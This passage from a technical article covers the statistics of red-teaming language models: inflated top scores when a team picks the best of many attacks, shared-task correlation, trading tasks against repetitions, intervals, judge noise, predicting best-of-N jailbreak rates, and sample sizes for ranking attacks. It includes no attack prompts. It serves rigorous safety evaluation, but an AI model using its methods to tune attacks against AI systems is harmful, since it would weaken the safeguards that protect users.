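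The true rates may also be far from normally distributed. Red-team pools often include attacks that never work on a given target, and these can make the formula's estimate much too low. If ten of 20 attacks have a true rate of zero and the other ten have a true rate of 30%, the winner will almost always come from the second group, so on ten tasks the inflation is that of ten equal attacks, about 23 points. But the zeros raise *t* to 15 points and lower the average noise in the pool, so the formula gives only about 11 points. A team can avoid most of this error by leaving out the attacks that never work before it estimates *t*. A similar problem may explain part of the error in the prompt experiments, where a few very bad rewrites widened the spread without adding any strong candidates.

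Viakhirev and colleagues also derive an upper bound that holds for any noise distribution. For independent attacks, the expected largest error is at most √((*K* − 1)/(2*K*)) times the square root of the summed variances. In the 20-attack example the bound is 45 points, well above the actual 28, so it is more useful for catching implausible estimates than as an estimate.

### Attacks on the same tasks share their luck

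So far we have assumed that each attack runs on its own tasks. Most red teams instead run every attack on the same list, so if the list happens to contain many easy tasks, all the scores rise together. This shared shift doesn't affect which attack comes first, and it averages out to zero over repeated screens, so the inflation comes only from noise that differs between attacks.

If every pair of measured rates has the same correlation *r*, the separate part makes up a share 1 − *r* of the noise variance. In the equal case the inflation therefore shrinks to

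*m* × *s* × √(1 − *r*).

With 20 attacks on ten tasks and *r* = 0.5, the inflation falls from 27 points to 19. When the attacks' true rates differ, *s*² becomes *s*²(1 − *r*) wherever it appears in the earlier formula. For a *t* of 10 points, the inflation then falls from 22 points to 14, and the winner's true rate rises from 41% to 43%, because the screen picks better when less of the noise is separate for each attack. Using the same tasks for every attack is usually the better design, since it requires no extra runs.

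Data from Viakhirev and colleagues indicate how large *r* can be. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, the number of worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. With 64 shared questions from one benchmark, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.15 points. If the errors were independent but individually just as large, the largest would average about 8.5 points, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.64. The same calculation for their three other language benchmarks gives values between 0.54 and 0.75.

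They also gave each configuration eight questions of its own, and the gap between the top score and the best configuration's accuracy rose from 3.1 to 18.9 points. Both designs used the same total number of questions, but the one with shared questions needed eight times as many runs. Much of the sixfold difference therefore comes from the extra runs, and a red team with a fixed number of runs should expect a smaller benefit from sharing tasks.

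Attacks may also be less correlated than these configurations, because the target's random sampling is separate for every run. Suppose every attack has a 50% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Although the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, *r* is only 0.19 with one run per task, and the inflation in the equal case falls by just a tenth. The results of Maple and colleagues also suggest a low correlation, since 0.1 to 0.2 would account for the overlap between the tasks that their three attack templates broke. But those results cover one attack family on one model, and a pool of near-identical rewrites could be much more correlated.

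A team can estimate *r* from its own screen by averaging the correlation between pairs of attacks across tasks. With only ten tasks the estimate will be rough, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the attacks are independent.

Noise shared by all the candidates doesn't inflate the top score, but it does make it uncertain. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, correcting for each candidate's separate noise removed most of the average overstatement of the loops' gains with 16 items. Errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points remained within individual settings because all the candidates shared them.

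### The effective number of candidates

Correlation can also be expressed as a reduction in the effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent attacks that would produce the same inflation as the actual pool. Twenty attacks with an *r* of 0.5 are equivalent to six or seven independent ones in the equal case, and twenty with an *r* of 0.19 are equivalent to about 13.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint posted in August that has not been peer reviewed, measured both the inflation and the effective number of prompts. It used three text-classification tasks and two small language models, with 1 to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 test items. The inflation grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly with the square root of the number of items. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on one task. The preprint also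 reports that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones.

These two results are hard to reconcile if "effective number" has the meaning given above. With 100 items, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 5 points, so an inflation of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. An inflation that large would require about 16 independent candidates, while three or four would produce at most about 5 points.

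Part of the discrepancy may come from how the preprint calculates the effective number of prompts. One of its two estimators is the participation ratio, which measures how many independent patterns of variation the scores contain. For *K* equally correlated candidates, it equals *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*²). A ratio of 3.5 for 105 prompts implies an *r* of about 0.53, and with that correlation the pool would have the same inflation as about 15 independent prompts. The inflation could then be as high as 8.7 points, almost exactly what the preprint measured, but only if the prompts were close to 50% accurate. The other estimator is calculated from the observed selection gap, so it should give a number nearer 16, yet the preprint reports that the two agree. The discrepancy therefore remains, and a red team that put an effective number of 2 or 3 into the inflation formula could easily underestimate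 the inflation by half.

The preprint also compares prompts by origin. The ratio of effective to actual candidates was 0.017 to 0.041 for prompts written by a language model, and 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations. If this carries over to attacks, a hundred machine-written variants might inflate the top score little more than a handful of handwritten ones would, and might also add little variety. But the ratio falls as the group grows. With an *r* of 0.6, the participation ratio is 0.24 of the total for a group of ten and 0.03 for a group of 80, so the comparison is only meaningful between groups of similar size.

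### Searching until something works

The formulas assume that the team fixes its list of attacks and runs all of them before looking at the results. Many red teams instead use the results of each round to choose the attacks for the next.

The simplest departure is to stop at the first impressive score. Suppose a team tries attacks one at a time on ten tasks each, every attack has a true success rate of 30%, and the team stops when one succeeds on at least six tasks. The team will need about 21 attacks on average, and the attack it reports will average 63%. The inflation is 33 points on average, however early the search ends. If the third attack meets the threshold, the formula for three attacks would give an inflation of about 12 points, because it doesn't account for the stopping rule.

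Stopping partway through a single attack has a similar effect. Suppose a team runs an attack once, stops if it succeeds, and otherwise runs it a second time. With a true rate of 30%, the measured rate is 100% in 30% of cases, 50% in 21% and zero in the remaining 49%, which averages 40.5%. This average is too high because sequences that begin with a success are shorter but count as much as the longer ones. The team still expects 0.51 successes from 1.7 runs, which is exactly 30%. This follows from Wald's equation, a classical result that de la Pena and colleagues extend to the best of several candidates. Over many such attacks, a team can therefore get about the right average rate by dividing total successes by total runs instead of averaging the percentages.

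Tuning an attack on the screening tasks is harder to allow for. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that once a search reuses test items for tuning, the winner's score may not estimate its performance on new data. This is because each round is another chance for a version to survive by luck, and because the attack may get better at those particular tasks without improving on others. Repeating the runs on the same tasks would reveal inflation from luck but not from specialisation.

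Luck alone can inflate the top score considerably. In the main experiment of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the model that wrote new instructions saw examples of failures from a separate set of items, so the test items were used only to choose between versions. After up to 20 rounds of four rewrites, the final instruction's score on 16 test items still exceeded its accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. When the researchers started a newer model from an instruction that was already good, the average gains on 16 test items in the first four runs on each of two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points. On new items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

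The inflation doesn't add up from round to round, because a version that won partly through luck has an inflated score that its successors must beat. With 16 items, later replacements overstated their improvement by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicted for fresh items. For first-round replacements, made before any items were reused, the model predicted 9.0 points and the observed overstatement was 9.1.

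Evidence is mixed on whether a simple count of candidates can account for the whole search. The researchers also applied the inflation formula to two existing prompt optimizers. GEPA builds new prompts from earlier ones that scored well on the same items, and where its overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. MIPROv2 starts from a fixed set of proposed instructions, and in one case the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points when the actual overstatement was 5.5. However, the August preprint reproduced the measured inflation of a live evolutionary search on all three of its tasks, within a 90% prediction band, by drawing prompts and items at random from stored results. That search may have gained little from its adaptive steps, or the band may have been too wide to reveal a difference.

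The estimate also depends on whether a team counts every variant it tried as a candidate or only the attacks it reports. Suppose it reports five attacks, each chosen as the best of 20 variants on the same ten tasks. If the variants were equally strong and independent, the inflation would be 38 points, the same as for 100 attacks, rather than the 17 points estimated from five. With a correlation of 0.5 between all the variants, it would still be about 26 points.

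A variant counts toward *K* if a good result on the screening tasks could have made it the reported attack. This includes variants that the team dropped after two or three early failures, since they would have stayed in with better luck. It excludes variants that the team rejected based on results from other tasks, because luck on those tasks didn't affect the screening scores. Trying several judges or scoring cutoffs and keeping the one that gives the highest rate also increases *K*. If nobody recorded the abandoned variants, the team can't recover *K* from the final table, and will probably underestimate the inflation if it counts only the listed attacks.

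## Dividing runs between tasks and repetitions

The inflation formula depends on the standard error of one attack's measured rate, and the examples so far assumed one run per task. A team with 100 runs per attack could instead run each attack ten times on each of ten tasks. This can more than double the standard error, and the inflation grows with it. For 20 equally strong attacks, each with a true rate of 30% and tested on its own set of tasks, the top score could be about 20 points too high instead of 9.

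### The variance of a repeated measurement

As before, *p*(*t*) is the probability that one run of the attack succeeds on task *t*, and its average over all tasks, *p*, is the one-shot rate. The error in the measured rate comes partly from the draw of tasks (Wang's "data variance") and partly from the randomness of single runs (Wang's "prediction variance").

A single run on a random task has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Let *c* be the share of it that comes from differences between tasks:

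*c* = Var[*p*(*t*)] / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

This share is also the correlation between two runs of the attack on the same task. It is zero if the attack has the same chance on every task, and one if each task always gives the same result. (The earlier *r* was a correlation between different attacks.)

Averaging *R* repetitions divides the run-to-run part by *R* but leaves the task part as it was, so one task's average has variance *p*(1 − *p*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*R*]. Averaging over *T* independently drawn tasks divides all of this by *T*, which gives

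variance = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*R* − 1)*c*] / (*TR*).

If runs are independent, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. For a true rate of 30% and 100 runs, it is about 4.6 percentage points.

| Tasks × repetitions | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 × 2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
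| 20 × 5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 × 10 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 13.8 |

More repetitions would barely help the ten-task design. With *c* at 0.5, even unlimited repetitions on ten tasks leave a standard error of 10.2 points, the same as running 20 tasks once each. In general, *T* tasks with unlimited repetitions give the same standard error as *T*/*c* tasks run once each.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a benchmark where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes *c* one third. Answering every question a second time cuts the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions would halve it. No number of repeated answers can cut the variance by more than two thirds.

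*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) provides data for calculating *c* for real attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues ran three attacks on 159 tasks against two older models, with two judges, and used a beta distribution to describe how the success probability varies between tasks. A beta distribution with parameters α and β implies *c* = 1/(α + β + 1), and their 12 fitted pairs give values from 0.06 to 0.63, with a median of about 0.23. Compared with the same number of runs on separate tasks, ten repetitions per task multiply the standard error by 1.25 at the lowest *c* and by 2.6 at the highest. An attempt in this experiment could include a newly generated attack prompt, so repeating one fixed prompt would probably give a higher *c*.

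I know of a direct comparison of designs for question-answering agents, but none as direct for attacks. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) compared two search strategies using three designs, each of which used about 34 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. It was 1.18 with 298 questions and three searches per question, and 1.54 with 174 questions, two searches per question and five answers per search.

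Miller advises against setting the target's temperature to zero to avoid run-to-run noise. At that setting the target always picks its most likely output, which changes the behaviour under test and can turn the noise into differences between tasks. In his example, where chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the target then always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. The variance between questions triples, and a single run is no more precise than before. Ning and colleagues found something similar with real agents. At temperature zero, repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error of their comparison barely changed, at 2.38 points instead of 2.36. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable output either. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic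 models ten times each at that setting, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When repetitions are worth their cost

Repetitions make sense when a new task is expensive, for instance because someone has to build a simulated workplace and write scoring rules for it. If a new task costs as much as *a* runs, the total cost is *T*(*a* + *R*). Multiplying this by the variance and minimising over *R* gives

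best *R* = √(*a*(1 − *c*)/*c*).

With *a* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, the best *R* is about 4.5. For a budget equivalent to 1,000 runs and a true rate of 30%, 40 tasks with five repetitions each would give a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. The standard error would be 6.7 points with 47 tasks run once each, and 6.6 points with 25 tasks run 20 times each.

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how often to measure each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a patient costs 60 units and a measurement costs 10. The trial costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight. The cost changes little near the optimum, so a rough guess at *c* is usually good enough.

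In a screen, the team can use the same tasks for all *K* attacks, so *a* in the formula becomes *a*/*K*. If adding a task takes the same resources as 20 runs and the team is screening 20 attacks, the best *R* at *c* = 0.5 falls to one. Repetition is therefore seldom worthwhile in a large screen, even when each task takes a lot of resources. It may be worthwhile later, when the team measures only one or two attacks.

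Repetitions are also worthwhile when the team makes claims only about the tasks it tested. The choice of tasks then adds no error, and the variance shrinks to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/(*TR*). In the ten-by-ten example, the standard error falls from 10.7 points to 3.2. CAISI's 25 attempts on each of five malicious goals are informative about those five goals but give little information about any other goal. If the tasks are a random sample from a finite list and the claim covers the whole list, the task part of the variance shrinks by a factor of about 1 − *T*/*N*, where *N* is the length of the list. Running 40 of 50 tasks removes about four fifths of the task part.

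An at-least-once rate needs repetitions too, because single runs contain no information about how often a second try would succeed where the first failed.

### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

The simplest pilot runs an attack twice on each of a few dozen tasks. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree, then

*c* ≈ 1 − *d* / (2*p*(1 − *p*)),

with the measured rate in place of *p*. Suppose 24 of 80 runs on 40 tasks succeed, and the two runs disagree on eight tasks. Then *p* is 0.3, *d* is 0.2 and *c* comes to about 0.52. With more repetitions, the team can use the variance of the task averages, *v*, and calculate (*Rv*/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1)/(*R* − 1). Either formula can give a slightly negative number by chance, which the team should treat as zero.

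Such an estimate is imprecise. In the 40-task example, its standard error is about 0.15, so the true *c* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Ning and colleagues found their split unstable, as their estimate of the share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% with two searches per question to 31.6% with five on the same 48 questions.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends at least three phrasings of each question to estimate the variance, and then as many questions as the budget permits. A team measuring a one-shot rate on randomly drawn tasks can get a standard error without repetitions, because the spread of the task averages already includes both kinds of noise. It does need repetitions to find *c*, which matters mainly if the team is considering repeating runs in the main test.

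Old results can sometimes replace a pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied coding tasks from 12 software repositories, where the relevant correlation is between tasks from the same repository. Results from three earlier AI systems were enough to predict how much the score's standard deviation would grow for a typical new system if 40 tasks came from only two repositories. The median error was 1%, though most individual predictions were between 11% too low and 13% too high. Attacks may be less alike than those systems. For the same target and judge, the fits of Feng and colleagues imply values of *c* from 0.17 for one attack to 0.63 for another, so a value from an old attack is only a rough guide to a new one.

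### Intervals for a handful of tasks

The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can fail badly with ten tasks. If no run succeeds, for example, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

With one run on each independently drawn task, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution however much the tasks differ in difficulty, so *c* doesn't matter and a team can use an exact binomial interval. For three successes on ten tasks, the lower limit is the true rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. A Bayesian interval that initially assumes all rates are equally likely is slightly narrower.

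| Design | Successes | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks × 1 run | 3 | Exact | 7% to 65% |
| 10 tasks × 1 run | 3 | Bayesian | 11% to 61% |
| 10 tasks × 10 runs | 30 | Exact, wrongly treating all runs as independent | 21% to 40% |
| 10 tasks × 10 runs | 30 | Approximate Bayesian, *c* = 0.5 | 14% to 53% |
| 100 tasks × 1 run | 30 | Exact | 21% to 40% |

With one run on each of ten tasks, the exact interval is almost 60 percentage points wide. The Bayesian interval is about 50 points wide, and running each task ten times narrows it to about 40. Pooling those 100 runs makes the interval look 19 points wide, but the pooled interval would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. Miller warns against this pooling because answers to the same question aren't independent.

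For the fourth row, I divided the 100 runs by 1 + 9*c*, which equals 5.5, so they are equivalent to about 18 independent runs with 5.5 successes. Adding one success and one failure for the uniform prior gives a beta distribution with parameters 6.5 and 13.7, and the interval is its middle 95%. This method treats *c* as known, so the interval is still somewhat too narrow if *c* comes from a small pilot.

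Pooling is most misleading when an attack never works. If all 100 runs on ten tasks fail, the pooled upper limit on the attack's success rate is 3.6%. But if each task always gives the same result, the 100 runs provide only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 31%. A reader could take the 3.6% as evidence of a strong defence.

Tasks can also resemble one another. Qiu built sets of 100 mathematics problems from templates, some with a different template for every problem and others with ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score only 51% of the time. Repeatedly resampling whole templates from the test data, a standard remedy, raised this to 85%. Widening the intervals by √(1 + (*V* − 1)ρ), where *V* is the number of variants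 per template and ρ is their correlation in separate pilot data, raised it to between 93% and 98% across the designs that concentrated problems in a few templates. A red team whose 100 tasks are ten scenarios, each worded ten ways, should therefore count them as about ten independent tasks.

The similarity isn't always so strong. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in Qiu's mathematics problems, but repositories explained only 3% to 4% in the coding tasks. The correction failed for at-least-once rates. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score only 76% of the time.

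For the winner of a screen, all these intervals are still centred too high.

### Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks against five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five random starting points (seeds) for each attack. Two judge models scored the results. The researchers base their claim that single-verdict rates are inflated on a 12-to-24-point drop, which appeared in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge that they compared.

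The drop seems to come from the judge rather than the target. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates for one and ten verdicts were identical. New responses from a randomly sampling target would have changed the rates even with a perfectly consistent judge, so the ten verdicts were probably all on the same response.

If *q* is the chance that the judge calls a given response harmful, a single verdict estimates the average of *q*. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row estimates the average of *q*<sup>10</sup>, which is never higher. Suppose every response is harmful and the judge recognises each one with a probability of 95%, independently each time. The one-verdict rate is then 95%, slightly below the true rate of 100%, while the ten-verdict rate is about 60%. A single verdict overstates success only if the judge's false positives outnumber its false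 negatives, and the study has no human labels to check this. Averaging the ten verdicts would have reduced the judge's noise while still estimating the average of *q*.

Fixing the judge's temperature at zero makes its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. For one attack, the ten-verdict rate was 86% at a temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of one. Without labels, there is no way to tell whether either rate is correct.

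Monteuuis and colleagues also claim that the ranking of attacks survives all these changes, but it is unclear how many tasks they based this on. They attribute one large swing partly to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", yet they report 1,000 prompts in the appendix. The rates they quote in the text, such as 96%, 80%, 86% and 32%, are all multiples of two percentage points, as they would be with ten prompts and five seeds.

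If there were only ten prompts, an 80% rate would have a standard error of about 10 points at *c* = 0.5. The study's confidence intervals treat every combination of prompt and seed as independent, which would give a standard error of 5.7 points. Repeated verdicts on the same responses, and new seeds on the same prompts, also can't show whether different prompts would change the ranking. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a red team can rank its attacks from one small set of tasks. Even on the same prompts, one group of results varied by 50 points between seeds.

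### How reliably a single prompt works

A team that wants to know how reliable a particular prompt is has to run it repeatedly. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 prompts and ran each one 50 times. They used GPT-4o, an older model, to write the prompts, act as the target and judge the results. They call a prompt's expected success rate its discoverability, because an attacker with few tries is more likely to notice a prompt that usually works. Most prompts had rates near zero, but a smaller group worked fairly often. Running each prompt once gives the same average rate but can't distinguish prompts that usually work from those that succeeded once by chance.

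Freenor and colleagues chose 384 because that many single runs give a margin of error of at most 5 points for the average. They settled on 50 repetitions mainly as a compromise to limit computation, though they also report that further repetitions hardly changed the rates. This is plausible for prompts that almost never work, but for a prompt with a true rate of 50%, 50 runs still leave a margin of about 14 points. The repetitions also add little precision to the overall average. At an average rate of 50% and with *c* at 0.5, they cut its margin from 5 points to 3.6 but require 50 times as many runs.

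Repeated measurements helped Freenor and colleagues improve the prompt generator. It improved more when they fed it contrasts between prompts with high and low success rates over 50 runs than when they used single successes and failures. They kept the best of ten versions with each method, so selection bias may account for some of the improvement.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

An at-least-once rate over 1,000 tries is expensive to measure directly. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict it from fewer runs. It first fits the beta distribution to the number of successes on each task. The parameter α describes how many tasks have a very small but nonzero chance of success, and these are the tasks that additional tries eventually break. For large numbers of tries, the share of tasks still unbroken falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, so a team that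 has measured the at-least-once rate over *n* tries can predict

rate over *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate over *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>.

If 100 tries break half of the tasks and α is 0.3, 1,000 tries should halve the unbroken share and break about 75% of the tasks.

For each of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 runs per task to establish the true success rates. They then used SABER to estimate the success rate over 1,000 tries from a random 100 runs per task. Its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 listed errors average 1.66.) The baseline, which puts each task's measured one-shot rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, was off by 12.04 points because it treats every task without a success in 100 runs as unbreakable.

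The hundred samples are per task, which makes 15,900 runs per combination, far more than most screens can include. Smaller samples also worked in the two cases that Feng and colleagues report in detail. With ten runs per task, SABER predicted the rates over 50 tries to within 2 points. Using data from only 40 of the 159 tasks raised its average error on the full set from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. However, it implies that enough tries will break every task, which may be wrong for a well-defended target. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a share of unbreakable tasks, but this share is difficult to estimate because if 100 tries at a task fail, the task could be unbreakable or just very hard. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, which would make a target look safer than it is.

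The judge's mistakes affect both the prediction and the supposed true value, and they build up over 1,000 tries, so the small prediction error doesn't show that the rates are correct.

Feng and colleagues also compared ways to divide runs between tasks and repetitions. With about 800 runs, the average error was 3.42 points for 159 tasks with five runs each, 2.98 for 80 tasks with ten, and 3.46 for 40 tasks with 20. (The paper labels this budget as 8,000, but multiplying tasks by runs gives 800.) With about 8,000 runs, using all 159 tasks gave the lowest error, but only by about 0.1 points. In a simulation with 10,000 runs and no limit on the number of tasks, they estimated α most precisely with about ten runs on each of 1,000 tasks. Around ten repetitions per task is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating an at-least-once rate over many tries, and a team with budget for more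 runs should generally add tasks first.

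## How many runs a reliable ranking of attacks takes

A ranking depends on the differences between success rates, and each measured difference includes the errors in both rates. Ranking two attacks therefore takes more tasks than measuring either one to the same precision, and finding the strongest of many takes even more.

### Telling two attacks apart

Suppose attacks A and B have true one-shot rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, and each runs once on its own *n* tasks. Before the test, the team decides how often it can accept being wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the attacks are equally strong, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as assumed. The second probability is the power of the test. The number of tasks per attack is then

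*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Separating 40% from 30% takes about 355 tasks per attack, while separating 50% from 30% takes about 90. Doubling the gap cuts the number of tasks to roughly a quarter because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

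Few screens are anywhere near large enough to rank attacks reliably. In the screen by Nguyen and colleagues, the best attack succeeded on 30% of 50 tasks and the runner-up on 22%. If those were the true rates, the team would need about 470 tasks per attack to tell the two attacks apart.

Planning a new test around the gap seen in a screen is risky, because choosing the attack with the highest score tends to exaggerate its lead. It is safer to plan around the smallest gap that would change a decision. Even without selection, a gap that barely reaches significance is a weak basis for planning. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two language models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 benchmark questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. If 0.46 points were the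 true gap, a repeat of the same test would reach significance only about half the time.

A significance test may also require more tasks than a team needs. If the team only wants to pick the stronger of two attacks, with true success rates of 40% and 30%, running each on about 32 tasks will put the stronger one first 80% of the time. With 355 tasks each, it comes first more than 99% of the time. The extra tasks help convince a sceptical reader that the order is not due to chance.

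### Running both attacks on the same tasks

When both attacks run on the same tasks, the team can compare them task by task. Only the tasks on which one attack succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. In the invented five-task screen, Attack A led Attack B by three successes to two, but their results differed only on task 3.

If two attacks are equally strong, a task on which only one succeeds is as likely to favour either. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, checks whether these disagreements are split too unevenly to be plausibly due to chance. Five disagreements that all favour the same attack give a p-value of 0.063, so a team needs at least six to reach the 5% level. The winner in the screen by Nguyen and colleagues led by four tasks, which is not significant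 at that level however the two attacks' successes overlapped. Even in the most favourable case, where the runner-up never succeeded on a task that the winner failed, the p-value would be 0.125.

For planning, let *d* be the share of tasks on which the attacks disagree and δ the gap between their true rates. The required number of shared tasks is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

| Share of tasks with a disagreement | Tasks needed to separate 40% from 30% |
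|---|---|
| 46% (the attacks' results are unrelated) | 354 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 20% | 150 |

In the last row, the team would see about 30 disagreements, of which 22 or 23 would favour the stronger attack.

A smaller gap can therefore be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods for answering questions about videos. Some pairs disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions. A 3.0-point gain between two such methods was more informative than a 3.5-point gain between methods that disagreed more often.

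Kotawala calculated the saving from using shared questions for 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard. The formula for shared questions required fewer questions than the formula for separate ones in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. Red teams will probably save less, because that factor implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results, whereas the overlap between the three attack templates tested by Maple and colleagues suggested 0.1 to 0.2. At that lower correlation, separating 40% from 30% still takes about 280 to 320 tasks. Miller's sample-size formula also assumes shared questions and includes a term for several answers per question, but repetitions can't make up for a short task list.

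### Finding the strongest of many

Testing all 190 pairs of 20 attacks for a 10-point gap, with a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the tests, would take about 900 tasks per attack. Teams usually need to know only which attack is strongest, not the full order, so the relevant measure is the probability that the strongest attack scores highest in the screen.

Suppose one attack has a true success rate of 50% and the other 19 have a rate of 30%, and each runs once on ten tasks of its own. The strong attack succeeds on *x* tasks with a probability given by the binomial distribution. It stands alone at the top if all 19 others succeed on fewer than *x*. Summing over every value of *x* gives

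P(alone at the top) = Σ P(strong attack scores *x*) × F(*x* − 1)<sup>19</sup>,

where F(*x* − 1) is the chance that one of the weaker attacks scores at most *x* − 1.

The sum is 24%, the share of screens in which the strong attack finishes first alone. It ties for first in another 20%, and at least one weaker attack beats it in the remaining 56%. Its 20-point advantage is not enough because it averages five successes, while the highest count among the other 19 attacks averages 5.8. If the team breaks ties at random, it picks the strong attack 32% of the time. With 100 tasks per attack, that rises to 98%.

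### When the wrong choice does little harm

The probability of a correct choice treats all mistakes alike, although picking an attack that is one point weaker than the best matters far less than picking one that is 20 points weaker. Selection loss measures the size of the mistake as the true rate of the strongest candidate minus that of the winner. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) calls its average the expected opportunity cost. *Selecting the highest probability in binomial or multinomial trials* (Levin and Robbins, 1981) equivalently judges selection procedures by the expected true rate of the candidate selected.

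The next table shows both measures for 20 attacks on 50 tasks each, where one attack leads and the other 19 all have a true rate of 30%.

| Lead of the strongest attack | Chance that it wins | Average selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 1.8 points |
| 5 points | 17% | 4.2 points |
| 10 points | 38% | 6.2 points |
| 20 points | 83% | 3.4 points |
| 30 points | 99% | 0.4 points |

The average loss is largest at intermediate leads, which are big enough to matter but too small for 50 tasks to detect reliably. With a lead of 2 points, the screen does hardly better than a random draw, which would be right 5% of the time, but a mistake loses only 2 points. With a lead of 30 points, a mistake would lose far more but almost never happens.

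Adding tasks is a poor way to separate attacks that are nearly tied. Distinguishing success rates of 31% and 30% with 80% power would take about 33,000 tasks per attack. If two attacks are exactly equal, no amount of testing will separate them, as *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) points out. Even on a benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. Allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

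A red team that reports a strict order of 20 attacks therefore usually claims more than it knows. It can still choose among them well enough for practical purposes if it decides in advance how large a difference it will ignore.

### Bechhofer's smallest difference worth detecting

Statisticians turned this idea into a method in the 1950s to find the best of several grains or drug treatments. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, proposed choosing enough observations to reach a desired probability of a correct ranking. The simplest version for a red-team screen has four steps.

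1. Choose δ, the smallest difference in success rate that matters. If the team would respond in the same way to an attack at 40% and one at 45%, then δ should be more than 5 points.
2. Choose the required probability of picking the strongest attack. It must be higher than 1/*K*, which a random pick would achieve.
3. Find the number of tasks that reaches this probability in the hardest case, where the strongest attack leads by exactly δ and all the others are tied behind it.
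4. Run every attack on that many tasks and pick the one with the highest score.

The guarantee holds whenever the strongest attack's true rate exceeds the runner-up's by at least δ. If the lead is smaller, the true rates lie in the indifference zone, where the method gives no guarantee about which attack ranks first.

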